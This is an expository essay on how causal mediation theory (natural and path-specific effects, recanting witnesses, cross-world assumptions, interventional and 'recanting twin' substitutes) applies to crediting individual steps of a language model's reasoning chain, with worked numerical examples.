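# Which steps of a reasoning chain can be given causal credit for the answer

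## Reasoning chains as causal graphs

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering a hard question. The text between the prompt and the final answer is called the reasoning chain, or chain of thought, and can be a few sentences or many pages long. Some of its sentences change the model's answer, but the model would have given the same answer without the others. Giving a step causal credit means claiming that it changed the answer, and this claim has several meanings.

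Knowing which steps caused the answer has practical uses. Someone debugging a wrong answer wants to find where the chain went wrong, and *Cliff Tokens* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, found that removing one badly placed token can rescue a failed attempt. Someone overseeing a model reads its chain for signs of trouble, but *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) points out that this monitoring is only as good as the link between the written reasoning and the computation behind the answer. Developers may also want to train models to rely on what they write. Paul, West and colleagues (2024) did this with small models in *Making Reasoning Matter*, using a training objective that included a measure of how much the answer depends on the chain.

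### How a model writes a chain

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes the main ways to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same text always continues in the same way. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after dividing the scores by a number called the temperature. Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the most probable token. In the textbook's four-word example, that probability rises from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1.

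A model generates the tokens of its answer by the same process as the tokens of its reasoning chain, and each token depends on all the tokens before it.

The dependence comes from a mechanism called attention. In a transformer, the usual type of network for language models, every token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer stores two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. When a later token passes through that layer, the network compares it with the stored keys and mixes in the values whose keys match best. The stored keys and values are called the key-value cache, which saves the program from recomputing old tokens and which experimenters can alter.

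The states cached for a sentence contain information from the sentences before it. So "change the first sentence and keep the second" is ambiguous. An experimenter can keep only the second sentence's words, in which case the network computes new states for them, or keep the old states as well.

A step is one unit of the chain, usually a sentence, and the analyst decides where to divide the chain. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) splits chains at sentence-ending punctuation. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose the units and divides the question in the same way. The choice of units can change the credit steps receive. For example, a mistake and its correction form a single step with little effect if they are in the same sentence, but a harmful step and a helpful one if they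 are in separate sentences.

### The graph and its equations

Take a chain of two steps, S1 and S2, and an answer Y. Let H be some feature of the prompt that an experimenter can switch on and off, such as a hint that a professor favours option B, and leave the rest of the prompt alone. Since each piece of text can depend on everything earlier, the causal graph has six arrows:

- H → S1, H → S2, H → Y
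- S1 → S2, S1 → Y
- S2 → Y

An arrow means that the later variable can, but need not, depend directly on the earlier one. The hint has four routes to the answer: directly, through S1 alone, through S2 alone, or through S1 and then S2. Each additional step doubles the number of routes, because a route can include the step or skip it. Ten steps give 1,024 routes, and thirty give more than a billion.

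*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) contains a graph of the same shape for a trial that invited unemployed people to job-search workshops. The workshops might ease depression by raising people's confidence, by helping them find work, by raising confidence that then helps them find work, or in some other way.

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and a noise term U:

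S1 = f₁(H, U₁)

S2 = f₂(H, S1, U₂)

Y = f_Y(H, S1, S2, U_Y)

In medicine or economics nobody knows these functions, and the noise stands for all the causes that the researchers left out of the model, as Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, explains. A language model is a much friendlier case. The functions are the network and the picking rule, run over and over, and the noise is the random numbers behind the sampling. Under greedy decoding there is no noise at all. (How much of this an experimenter can exploit depends on the access they have to the model.)

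The graph can also represent the possibility that the network determines the answer while processing the prompt and then generates reasoning to match. In that case, the prompt causes both S1 and Y, so they agree even though S1 has no effect on Y. Agreement between a step and the answer is therefore poor evidence that the step affected the answer.

Better evidence requires intervening, which means replacing a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaving the other equations alone. Turning a barometer's needle by hand is an intervention on the needle, and it does not change the weather, even though the two normally agree. Answering a counterfactual question takes more than an intervention, because the question is what would have happened in the same case, with the same noise, if one variable had been different. For example, comparing groups of patients does not settle whether a particular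 patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

### Four effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the standard definitions and illustrates them with a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease or change how the drug acts. Here, the hint corresponds to the drug and the written reasoning steps correspond to the aspirin. In the notation used here, h1 is a prompt with the hint, h0 is one without it, S is the whole chain, and Y is 1 if the model gives the hinted answer and 0 if not. Y(h1) is the value of Y under h1, S(h0) is the chain the model would have written under h0, and E is an average over many runs.

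The **total effect** lets everything downstream respond:

TE = E[Y(h1)] − E[Y(h0)]

For the drug, this is the difference in recovery between treated and untreated patients when all of them take aspirin as they please.

The **controlled direct effect** holds the steps in between at a chosen value s:

CDE(s) = E[Y(h1, s)] − E[Y(h0, s)]

To measure the controlled direct effect, an experimenter gives every patient the same dose of aspirin. With a model, the experimenter pastes the same chain after both prompts. The effect can differ greatly from one chain to another.

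The **natural direct effect** holds the chain at whatever it would have been without the hint:

NDE = E[Y(h1, S(h0))] − E[Y(h0)]

Each patient now gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. A manufacturer who hopes to stop the drug from causing headaches needs this number to know whether the drug would still work. Y(h1, S(h0)) is a nested counterfactual because it combines a prompt from one condition with a chain from the other.

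The **natural indirect effect** reverses the combination:

NIE = E[Y(h0, S(h1))] − E[Y(h0)]

Patients go without the drug but take the aspirin it would have led them to take. Paul and colleagues do something similar with text. They keep the question of whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, but follow it with a reasoning chain written for the question of whether Poseidon is similar to Neptune. The indirect effect has no controlled version because, as Pearl notes, holding variables constant cannot block the direct arrow, which has no variable on it.

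Some invented numbers show how the four come apart. Suppose all that matters about a chain is whether it contains a sentence arguing for the hinted option. The model writes such a sentence in 80% of runs with the hint and 20% of runs without it, and gives the hinted answer with these probabilities:

| | Sentence present | Sentence absent |
|---|---|---|
| Hint in the prompt | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| No hint | 0.5 | 0.1 |

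With the hint, the model gives the hinted answer 76% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2), and without it, 18% of the time, so the total effect is 0.58. The controlled direct effect is 0.4 if every chain contains the sentence and 0.1 if none does. The natural direct effect is 0.16 and the natural indirect effect is 0.24.

Those last two add up to 0.40, not 0.58. The missing 0.18 arises because the hint and the sentence strengthen each other, so it belongs to neither alone. Steen and Vansteelandt define the natural indirect effect with the treatment switched on rather than off, which gives 0.42 here and makes the two effects add up to 0.58. Both conventions are legitimate, but papers that use different ones can report different natural indirect effects for the same model and questions, so it is worth checking which one a paper uses.

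The natural direct and indirect effects can both be zero even when the total effect is not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing for this patient. Then the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect (with the treatment off) are both zero, even though the patient recovers because of the drug. A hint that changes the model's answer only when the chain also repeats it would behave the same way.

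### What "credit" can mean

The question "which step gets the credit?" can mean at least four different things, and a step can deserve much credit under one meaning and little under another.

Often people want to know what happens to the answer if somebody changes a step. This question concerns the effect of S1 on Y and need not involve the hint. Changing S1 measures its total effect if the model then rewrites S2, and a controlled direct effect if S2 stays as it was. The two effects differ whenever later text repairs earlier text. *Cliff Tokens* gives an example from a competition mathematics problem, in which the chance of success fell at two separate tokens, recovered after the model wrote "But wait", and the chain still ended at the right answer.

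How much a step affects the answer is separate from how much of the prompt's influence passes through it. For example, a step may do arithmetic that the answer depends on, but come out the same with or without a hint in the prompt. Changing that step would change the answer, yet it carries none of the hint's influence. To carry that influence, a step must both respond to the hint and affect the answer.

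One can go further and ask which route the influence takes. The hint might act through S1 on the answer directly, or through S1 by way of S2. For a person monitoring the chain the difference is real, since influence that skips S2 leaves S2 looking clean. Pearl defines such path-specific effects by switching arrows off rather than holding variables still: along the chosen route each variable receives the changed value, and along every other arrow it receives the value it would have had under h0. For the route H → S1 → S2 → Y this gives

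E[Y(h0, S1(h0), S2(h0, S1(h1)))] − E[Y(h0)]

S1 appears twice, once as the model writes it without the hint and once as the model writes it with the hint. A variable that must take two values at once is called a recanting witness, and it is the main obstacle to measuring the effect along each route separately.

Finally, someone may ask whether a step caused one particular answer. The step's average effect can mislead here. Weinberger retells an old example in which a squirrel kicks a golf ball that is rolling toward the hole. Such kicks lower the chance of the ball going in, but this time it goes in, and most people would count the kick among the causes. Similarly, a rambling detour in a reasoning chain may lower accuracy on average and still have led to the right answer in one run.

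Wei and colleagues work close to this level, which they call local causality. They keep one finished chain, delete a unit, and measure how the probability of each later unit changes. They distinguish this from studying how one step's internal states affect another's, and from resampling, where the model rewrites the rest of the chain many times. The local method takes little compute, but the model never writes what it would have written without the deleted unit. The scores therefore measure how strongly a unit supports the existing text, which is not quite the same as whether the answer would have changed.

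### Logical need and causal role

Reading the chain is not enough to determine which steps influenced the answer. Even if the conclusion follows only with the help of step 3, whether that step affected the answer depends on the particular network that produced it. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats a step's logical standing and its actual influence on the outcome as separate things to establish.

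Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane illustrate the gap with lookup puzzles about made-up words, in which the model has to find one entity and then use it to find the next. The model may write "Step 2: Grunkum" and yet compute the answer along an internal pathway that doesn't use that line. In that case, the answer depends on the intermediate result but not on the written step.

Steps that check the result may also do little, even when they look sensible. Scalena and colleagues cut chains off after each sentence and forced an answer. Typically one sentence, often around the middle of the chain, moved the model to its final answer. The rest, including passages that questioned or rechecked the result, barely changed its confidence. When they altered 20% of the numbers in the text after that sentence, the model they tested kept its answer in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered numbers in the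 text up to that point. They call the later text epiphenomenal, which is a little strong. When they altered half of its numbers, the model kept its answer in only 72% of runs, so the later text still affected the answer.

Conversely, text with no logical bearing on a problem can help a model solve it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 result by William Merrill and colleagues, in which models used strings of dots in place of a readable chain. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some learned from correct records of a search algorithm's steps, and others from records swapped between mazes, so that the reasoning was unrelated to the maze it accompanied. The second group performed about as well, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. But the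 experiment varied only what the models learned from, so it doesn't show how changing a single line of a trained model's chain would affect its answer.

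## When effects along separate routes can be identified

Epidemiologists tried to separate the routes from a cause to its effect long before anyone asked about reasoning chains. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), an account of the statistician's work, gives the example of quitting smoking, which lowers the risk of a heart attack. Part of the benefit may come from lower blood pressure, and the question is how large the benefit would have been if quitting had not changed blood pressure.

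The usual approach was to compare smokers and quitters who had the same blood pressure. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that this comparison can be biased. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, explains why with the example of a hallway light that has a switch at each end. Alice sees the light come on, knows she didn't touch her switch, and concludes that Uma used the other one. The switches are independent, but anyone who knows the state of the light can learn about one from the other. In the same way, among people with equal blood pressure, quitting becomes associated with anything else that affects blood pressure, such as a careful diet. If diet also affects the heart directly, the comparison mixes its effect with that of quitting.

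A randomised trial does not solve the problem either. Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, in which each person spends time both with and without the exposure, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. In the aspirin example, a crossover trial shows how each patient fares with and without the drug, but not how they would fare on the drug with the aspirin dose they would have chosen without the drug.

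An effect is identified if the results of the permitted experiments, together with the stated assumptions, determine its value. Here the permitted experiments are all those that set some of the variables and record the others. To prove that an effect is not identified, it is enough to find two causal models that give the same result for every such experiment but different values for the effect.

Robins and Greenland called their quantity the pure direct effect, and Pearl later renamed it the natural direct effect. Pearl identified it by adding an assumption. Take S(h0), the chain the model would write without the hint, and Y(h1, s), the answer it would give if someone pasted chain s after the hinted prompt. The assumption is that these two are statistically independent. Its name is cross-world independence, because the hint is absent in one case and present in the other. It allows one to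 multiply probabilities from separate experiments:

E[Y(h1, S(h0))] = Σₛ E[Y(h1, s)] · P(S(h0) = s)

The first factor comes from pasting chains after the hinted prompt, and the second comes from having the model write chains without the hint. The natural direct effect is the average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how often each chain occurs without the hint. In the invented example of the persuasive sentence, this gives 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16.

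### Four routes, three arrows

With two steps, there are four routes from H to Y, each with its own nested counterfactual. For each route, the table shows the outcome when the hint acts along that route and all other routes behave as if there were no hint. The effect along the route is the average of this outcome minus E[Y(h0)].

| Route switched on | Outcome | Versions of S1 needed |
|---|---|---|
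| H → Y | Y(h1, S1(h0), S2(h0, S1(h0))) | one |
| H → S2 → Y | Y(h0, S1(h0), S2(h1, S1(h0))) | one |
| H → S1 → Y | Y(h0, S1(h1), S2(h0, S1(h0))) | two |
| H → S1 → S2 → Y | Y(h0, S1(h0), S2(h0, S1(h1))) | two |

To measure the effect along the route H → S1 → Y, the model would have to answer after reading the first step written with the hint, followed by a second step that was written to follow the first step produced without the hint.

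Only three arrows leave H, because both routes through S1 begin with the same one. In general, a chain of n steps has 2ⁿ routes, but only n + 1 arrows leave H, one to each step and one to the answer. With ten steps, 512 of the 1,024 routes begin with H → S1, another 256 begin with H → S2, and so on, down to one route that goes through S10 alone and one that goes directly to Y.

An edge intervention changes what H passes along one of its arrows. It is like giving each step and the answer a separate copy of the prompt, with the hint in only some of the copies. A path-specific effect is edge-consistent if some way of handing out the copies would produce it. This requires all routes that begin with the same arrow to be on or off together. With two steps, there are 16 possible sets of routes and 8 ways to hand out the copies, so half of the sets are edge-consistent. With three steps, only 16 of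 the 256 sets are.

### The recanting witness theorem

Pearl (2001) noted that the effect along a route like H → S1 → S2 → Y is not identified even if all the noise terms are independent, and left the general rule for when such effects can be identified as an open problem. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) solved it in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*.

Suppose that the noise terms are independent and that no hidden variable affects two of the variables in the graph. Then experiments identify the effect along a chosen set of routes if and only if there is no recanting witness. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, give the definition as three conditions. A variable W is a recanting witness if

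- a switched-on path leads from H to W,
- a switched-on path leads from W to Y, and
- a switched-off path also leads from W to Y.

Avin and colleagues illustrate the theorem with AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. In their graph, everything except the headaches affects survival directly. Experiments can show how AZT would affect survival if patients took painkillers as though they had never had AZT. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so a researcher can switch off the arrow from AZT to headaches. Experiments can't answer the same question about antibiotics, because pneumonia would need to have its AZT value when it affects survival directly and its no-AZT value when it leads to antibiotics.

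The proof begins by moving the switched-off arrows upstream. If all the arrows out of a variable are off, one can switch off the arrows into it instead, and the effect stays the same. If there is no recanting witness, repeating this eventually leaves every switched-off arrow at H itself. Each variable then appears in only one version. Different variables have independent noise, so the probability of the whole outcome is a product of terms that separate experiments can supply. For two steps, let a₁, a₂ and a_Y be the prompts handed to S1, S2 and Y. The average outcome is

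Σ E[Y | a_Y, s1, s2] · P(s2 | a₂, s1) · P(s1 | a₁)

summed over all values of s1 and s2. Putting h0 or h1 in each of the three places gives all eight of the edge-consistent cases.

If there is a recanting witness, at least one switched-off arrow cannot be moved above it. The calculation then needs a joint probability for two versions of one variable, such as P(S1(h0) = r, S1(h1) = r′). Independence between noise terms does not help, because both versions depend on the same noise term, U₁.

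Avin and colleagues proved that experiments cannot determine this joint probability by building two models of a cause Z and its effect R, with noise that takes three equally likely values. In both models, R is 1 with probability 2/3 when Z is 0 and with probability 1/3 when Z is 1. But changing Z always changes R in the first model, while in the second it changes R for only one of the three noise values. They then added a variable V that copies R, and an outcome that is 1 if R, V or a coin flip is 1. Every experiment gives the same results in both models, but when R and V respond to different values of Z, the outcome is certain to be 1 in the first model and has probability 5/6 of being 1 in the second.

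For a chain in which each step can affect everything after it, this rules out nearly all single routes. However long the chain is, experiments can identify only the effects along the direct arrow and along the route through the last step alone. They can also identify the effects of some bundles of routes. For example, giving the hinted prompt to step 7 and the plain prompt to everything else identifies the effect of the hint entering the chain at step 7. But the amount of the hint's influence that passes through step 7 is not identified. Some of that influence comes through step 1, which also affects the answer by routes that avoid step 7, so step 1 is a recanting witness. The amount of influence that passes through a step is probably what most people have in mind when they ask about credit, but it can be identified only for the first step, or for the chain treated as a single block.

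The trial of job-search workshops has the same difficulty. Steen and Vansteelandt explain that the total effect through finding work is not identified, even though the researchers invited people at random, because confidence may also affect depression by other routes. The part that goes through work but not through earlier changes in confidence is identified, and corresponds to H → S2 → Y.

One can also split the total effect into n + 1 identified parts by starting with the plain prompt in every copy, switching the copies to the hinted prompt one at a time, and recording how much the average answer changes with each switch. These changes add up to the total effect. The parts can depend on the order of switching, because the hint's influence at one step may depend on whether other steps have already received it.

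### An effect anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7

A small example shows how much can remain undetermined. Let S1 be 1 if the first step favours option B, which happens in 80% of runs with the hint and 50% of runs without it. The second step always repeats the first step's verdict, so S2 = S1. Let Y be 1 if the two steps disagree and 0 if they agree. If they disagreed, the model might, for example, report a contradiction.

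In an ordinary run the steps always agree, so Y is 0 with or without the hint. To find the effect along H → S1 → Y alone, let Y respond to S1(h1) while S2 copies S1(h0). Y is now 1 exactly when those two versions differ, so the effect is

P(S1(h0) ≠ S1(h1))

Let p be the probability that the first step would favour B both with the hint and without it. The probability that it would favour B only without the hint is 0.5 − p, and the probability that it would do so only with the hint is 0.8 − p. The effect is the sum of these, 1.3 − 2p. Since p cannot be more than 0.5, the effect is at least 0.3. The probability that the step would favour B in at least one of the two cases is 0.5 + 0.8 − p, which cannot exceed 1, so p is at least 0.3 and the effect is at most 0.7.

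| How the two versions relate | B in both | B only with hint | B only without hint | B in neither | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much overlap as possible | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Independent | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| As little overlap as possible | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

Simple mechanisms produce both extremes. Let U₁ be a random number between 0 and 1, and suppose that without the hint the first step favours B when U₁ is below 0.5. If the step favours B with the hint when U₁ is below 0.8, the effect is 0.3. If it does so when U₁ is above 0.2, the effect is 0.7. The probabilities of 80% and 50% are the same for both mechanisms, and so are the results of every experiment that sets H, S1 or S2. Any one run either has the hint or lacks it, and thus reveals only one version of S1. (An experimenter who can reuse a run's random numbers is in a better position.)

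Extra assumptions can determine the value, but the experiments cannot confirm them. Assuming that the hint never turns the model away from option B gives exactly 0.3, while assuming that the two versions of S1 are independent gives 0.5. The second assumption is different from assuming independent noise terms, which concerns different variables rather than two versions of the same variable.

All eight edge-consistent effects in this example are zero because they involve only one version of the first step, and the second step copies it, so the two agree. A fair objection to the effect along H → S1 → Y is that it describes a situation that never arises when the model runs normally. I would not dismiss the effect for that reason alone, since the natural direct effect also combines conditions that never occur together, and many people want to know that effect.

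The range is this wide because Y depends on how the two versions of S1 compare. If each version instead contributed separately to Y, the joint probability would drop out and the averages would be enough. This is why Avin and colleagues list linear models as an exception to their theorem. In a linear model, the indirect effect is a sum over routes, and each route contributes the product of the coefficients on its arrows (Shimokawa, 2025, *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression*). But there is little reason to expect a language model's answer to be a linear function of its steps.

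### Hidden common causes

So far, no hidden variable affects two of the variables in the graph. Shpitser extended the theory to graphs where this does happen, using groups of variables called districts. Two variables are in the same district if a hidden cause affects both, or if a series of such links connects them. H is not in any district. A district is recanting if a switched-on route and a switched-off route both enter it directly from H. When the total effect is identified, the path-specific effect is identified if and only if no district is recanting. A recanting witness in the two-step graph is the special case in which the district is S1 alone and both routes enter through the same arrow.

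Edge consistency is therefore not enough when there are hidden common causes. The natural direct effect is always edge-consistent, since it needs only the hinted prompt for Y and the plain prompt for the chain S. But if a hidden variable U affects both S and Y, they form one district, which H enters by a switched-on arrow to Y and a switched-off arrow to S. Steen and Vansteelandt show where the calculation fails. It requires an average over U of the product

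P(y | h1, s, u) · P(s | h0, u)

and since the two factors involve different prompts, no experiment that leaves U unobserved reveals that average. The total effect has no such problem, because both factors then involve the same prompt.

An analyst can create a hidden common cause by leaving a step out. Suppose someone tracks S2 but not S1. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) gives the rule for redrawing a graph without its unobserved variables. The rule adds a link between S2 and Y to represent their shared dependence on S1, and keeps an arrow from H to each. S2 and Y then form a recanting district for the effect through S2. When S1 is in the graph, it is a recanting witness for the same effect, so the effect cannot be identified whether or not S1 is included.

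Measuring an additional variable sometimes helps identify an effect. Steen and Vansteelandt describe a treatment that affects a mediator M only through an earlier variable L, while a hidden cause affects both M and the outcome. The treatment's only arrow into the district of M and the outcome then points to the outcome, so the effect through M is identified. A researcher can compute it by using L in place of M.

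An effect can be identified on average but not within a subgroup. Malinsky and colleagues give a graph where this happens, along with a procedure that finds a formula for the effect whenever one exists. The subgroup can depend on something that happens after treatment, such as a bad reaction to a drug. So a result for all reasoning chains may not carry over when credit is assigned only among chains that ended in a wrong answer.

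### The dispute over cross-world assumptions

Even the identified effects depend on cross-world independence, and statisticians disagree about whether to accept it. Pearl's approach assumes that all the noise terms are independent, which implies cross-world independence because S(h0) depends only on the chain's noise and Y(h1, s) depends only on the answer's noise. Robins and Richardson object that this assumes more than any experiment could check. They prefer a weaker, single-world model, which assumes independence only between variables that could occur together under one consistent set of interventions.

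In the aspirin example, the single-world model assumes that the dose a treated patient would choose is independent of how that patient would fare on the drug with a fixed dose. A researcher could in principle test this by giving patients the drug, noting how much aspirin each is about to take, and then giving everyone the same dose. If the patients who were about to take more fare differently, the assumption is false, and so is the independent-noise model, which includes all the single-world assumptions. But to test the independent-noise model's cross-world assumption, the researcher would need to see what dose a patient chooses without the drug and how the same patient, in the same circumstances, fares with it. Randomising both the drug and the aspirin doesn't make this possible, and Steen and Vansteelandt conclude that no study design can verify or guarantee the cross-world assumption.

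The single-world assumptions can hold when the cross-world one fails. For example, a gene might make people take more aspirin only if they are not on the drug, and improve recovery only if they are. Because the gene affects only one of aspirin use and recovery in each group, there is no sign of a common cause in either group, yet S(h0) and Y(h1, s) both depend on the gene.

A defender of independent noise can reply that the gene is a hidden common cause that belongs in the graph, and that a gene that switches its two effects so neatly is contrived. That seems right. If a researcher has good grounds for thinking that nothing affects both aspirin use and recovery, those grounds will usually cover both conditions. But they come from background knowledge rather than the trial, and in medicine such knowledge is often limited.

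Pearl also points out that people ask cross-world questions in practice. He quotes a 1996 ruling on job discrimination in which an American court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". The effect of changing an applicant's race while keeping their qualifications as they actually were is a natural direct effect. Such a question can be useful even if its answer can't be identified, and some researchers have turned to substitutes that need no cross-world assumption.

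The two-step graph has 16 sets of routes. If we assume independent noise, we can identify the effects of 8 of them. Under the single-world model, we can identify the effects of only 2: the set with every route on, which gives the total effect, and the empty set, whose effect is zero by definition.

In the persuasive-sentence example, the natural direct effect was 0.16 under cross-world independence. Without that assumption, it can only be bounded, because it depends on how often two conditions hold in the same run. The unhinted chain contains the sentence in 20% of runs, and the model would give the hinted answer to the hinted prompt with that sentence in 90% of runs, so both hold in 10% to 20% of runs. The unhinted chain lacks the sentence in the other 80%, and the model would give the hinted answer to the hinted prompt without the sentence in 20% of runs, so both hold in 0% to 20% of runs.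 Adding the two ranges puts E[Y(h1, S(h0))] between 0.10 and 0.40. Subtracting the 0.18 for runs without the hint leaves a natural direct effect between −0.08 and 0.22, so the single-world assumptions are not enough to determine even whether the hint's direct effect raises or lowers the chance of the hinted answer.

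## Substitutes for effects that cannot be identified

When experiments cannot identify the effect researchers want, they can report a range of possible values, add an assumption, or estimate a different effect that the experiments do identify. A range like −0.08 to 0.22 is a legitimate result, but most recent work estimates a different effect. These substitutes have names and formulas similar to the originals, though their values can be very different.

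### Reporting a range

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, give the general formula behind that range, for a mediator and an outcome with two values each. Without cross-world independence, E[Y(h1, S(h0))] is at least

Σₛ max{0, P(S = s | h0) + P(Y = 1 | h1, s) − 1}

and at most

Σₛ min{P(S = s | h0), P(Y = 1 | h1, s)}

These bounds are sharp: some model that fits all the data reaches each end, so only a further assumption can narrow them.

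Robins and colleagues describe a more natural case with the same structure as the gene example, in which cross-world independence failed. In a trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, a random draw decides who gets the drug, and a clinic treats a side effect that can harm people's sight. People outside the trial buy ivermectin from local shops and have no clinic. Outside the trial, people's keenness to take medicine affects whether they take ivermectin but has no other influence on their sight. Inside it, keenness affects who accepts the clinic's treatment but not who gets ivermectin. Neither group shows any confounding, and an experiment that randomised both trial membership and ivermectin would not reveal any either. Yet the natural direct effect of joining the trial combines the ivermectin people would choose to take outside it with the clinic they would have inside it, and keenness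 affects both whether they take the drug and whether they accept the clinic's treatment. This makes bounds more attractive whenever nobody can confirm that the noise is independent.

With a recanting witness, the data give only a range for the effect, even if the noise terms are independent. In the two-step example, the range for the route H → S1 → Y is 0.3 to 0.7. The range is narrower when the step nearly always comes out the same. If the first step favoured option B in 98% of runs with the hint and 95% without it, the effect would be between 0.03 and 0.07.

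### Drawing a step at random

Interventional effects avoid the problem by drawing the mediator at random. Let G(h) be a second step picked from those the model writes under prompt h. The experimenter lets the model write its first step under one prompt, puts in a second step drawn under the same or another prompt, and records the answer. The average outcome is

E[Y(h, G(h′))] = Σ E[Y | h, s1, s2] · P(s1 | h) · P(s2 | h′)

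summed over all values of s1 and s2. Since G comes from a separate run, the formula never needs the joint probability of two versions of S1. It requires no unmeasured confounding, but no cross-world assumption.

Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, traces the idea to Robins in 2003 and counts Vansteelandt and Daniel (2017) among the many who have since worked with such effects. The standard definitions are:

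- direct effect: E[Y(h1, G(h0))] − E[Y(h0, G(h0))]
- indirect effect: E[Y(h1, G(h1))] − E[Y(h1, G(h0))]

In the two-step example, the answer is 1 if the steps disagree. A step written with the hint favours B 80% of the time, and a step drawn from unhinted runs does so 50% of the time. If the first step is written with the hint and the second is drawn from unhinted runs, they disagree half the time. Two independent steps from unhinted runs also disagree half the time, so the direct effect is 0. Two independent steps from hinted runs disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the indirect effect is 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18.

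The two effects add up to −0.18, but the hint's total effect is 0 because the second step normally copies the first. Drawing the second step separately breaks this link, so their sum is the total effect in the experiment rather than in the model's normal behaviour.

Miles's more basic objection is that an indirect effect should be zero if the treatment does not alter any individual's outcome by changing the mediator. Interventional effects can be nonzero even then.

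Suppose half of a model's runs begin with a promise to check everything, whether or not the hint is present. The other half begin by citing the professor if the hint is present and neutrally if it isn't. The second step argues for option B only if the first step cited the professor, but the argument changes the answer only if the first step promised to check. The hint therefore changes the second step only in the other half of runs, where the change doesn't affect the answer. So the hint never affects the answer through the second step.

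If we draw the second step at random from hinted runs, half of the draws argue for B. Half of those are placed in runs that promised to check, so the model gives the hinted answer 25% of the time. Draws from unhinted runs never argue for B, so the interventional indirect effect is 0.25, even though no run is affected through the second step. In Miles's own counterexample, the effect can get arbitrarily close to 0.25 or −0.25.

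VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen expected this kind of case only "in extremely unusual settings", since the runs where the hint changes the step would have to be entirely different from the runs where the step affects the answer. Miles replies that ruling it out requires an explicit assumption. Even assuming that the two groups overlap doesn't guarantee the right sign, because the interventional effect can be positive when every individual effect is negative or zero. The mediation reading holds if the prompt and the second step have no interaction on the average outcome, but then the natural indirect effect is also identified.

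An interventional effect still correctly predicts what happens if someone replaces a step with one drawn from other runs. That is useful to anyone planning such replacements, but it isn't evidence that the hint normally affects the answer through that step.

### Recanting twins

Díaz (2022), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, tries to keep the separate routes. Where a route needs two versions of the first step, one is the model's own and the other is a "recanting twin", an independent draw T(h) from the first steps written under prompt h. If the direct arrow from the hint to the answer is already on, the effect along H → S1 → Y is

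E[Y(h1, S1(h1), S2(h0, T(h0)))] − E[Y(h1, S1(h0), S2(h0, T(h0)))]

and the effect along H → S1 → S2 → Y is

E[Y(h1, T(h1), S2(h0, S1(h1)))] − E[Y(h1, T(h1), S2(h0, S1(h0)))]

The routes H → Y and H → S2 → Y do not need a twin. The four effects generally do not add up to the total effect, so Díaz adds a fifth term for the difference. This term is zero if S1 is not a recanting witness.

In the two-step example, the first formula gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the second gives 0.32 − 0.5 = −0.18. The table compares the methods when H → S1 → Y is switched on first and H → S1 → S2 → Y second.

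| | H → S1 → Y | H → S1 → S2 → Y | Fifth term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural effects | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.7 to −0.3 | none | 0 |
| Interventional effects | 0 | −0.18 | none | −0.18 |
| Recanting twins | 0 | −0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |

The interventional effects appear under single routes only because the hint has no direct arrow to S2 or Y here. Díaz starts with the hint everywhere and removes it one route at a time. That approach would make the twin effects −0.18 and 0 instead.

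The twin effects along H → S1 → Y are zero, but the natural effect is at least 0.3, so a twin effect of zero is not evidence that a route is inactive.

Díaz's main claim for the method is that the twin effect is zero whenever the route affects no individual. This is true if one of the arrows on the route is missing for everyone, but false in the example of the model that promises to check. A twin promises to check half the time, and half of the second steps argue for B, so the twin effect along H → S1 → S2 → Y is 0.25, the same as the interventional effect. Miles's objection therefore also applies to recanting twins.

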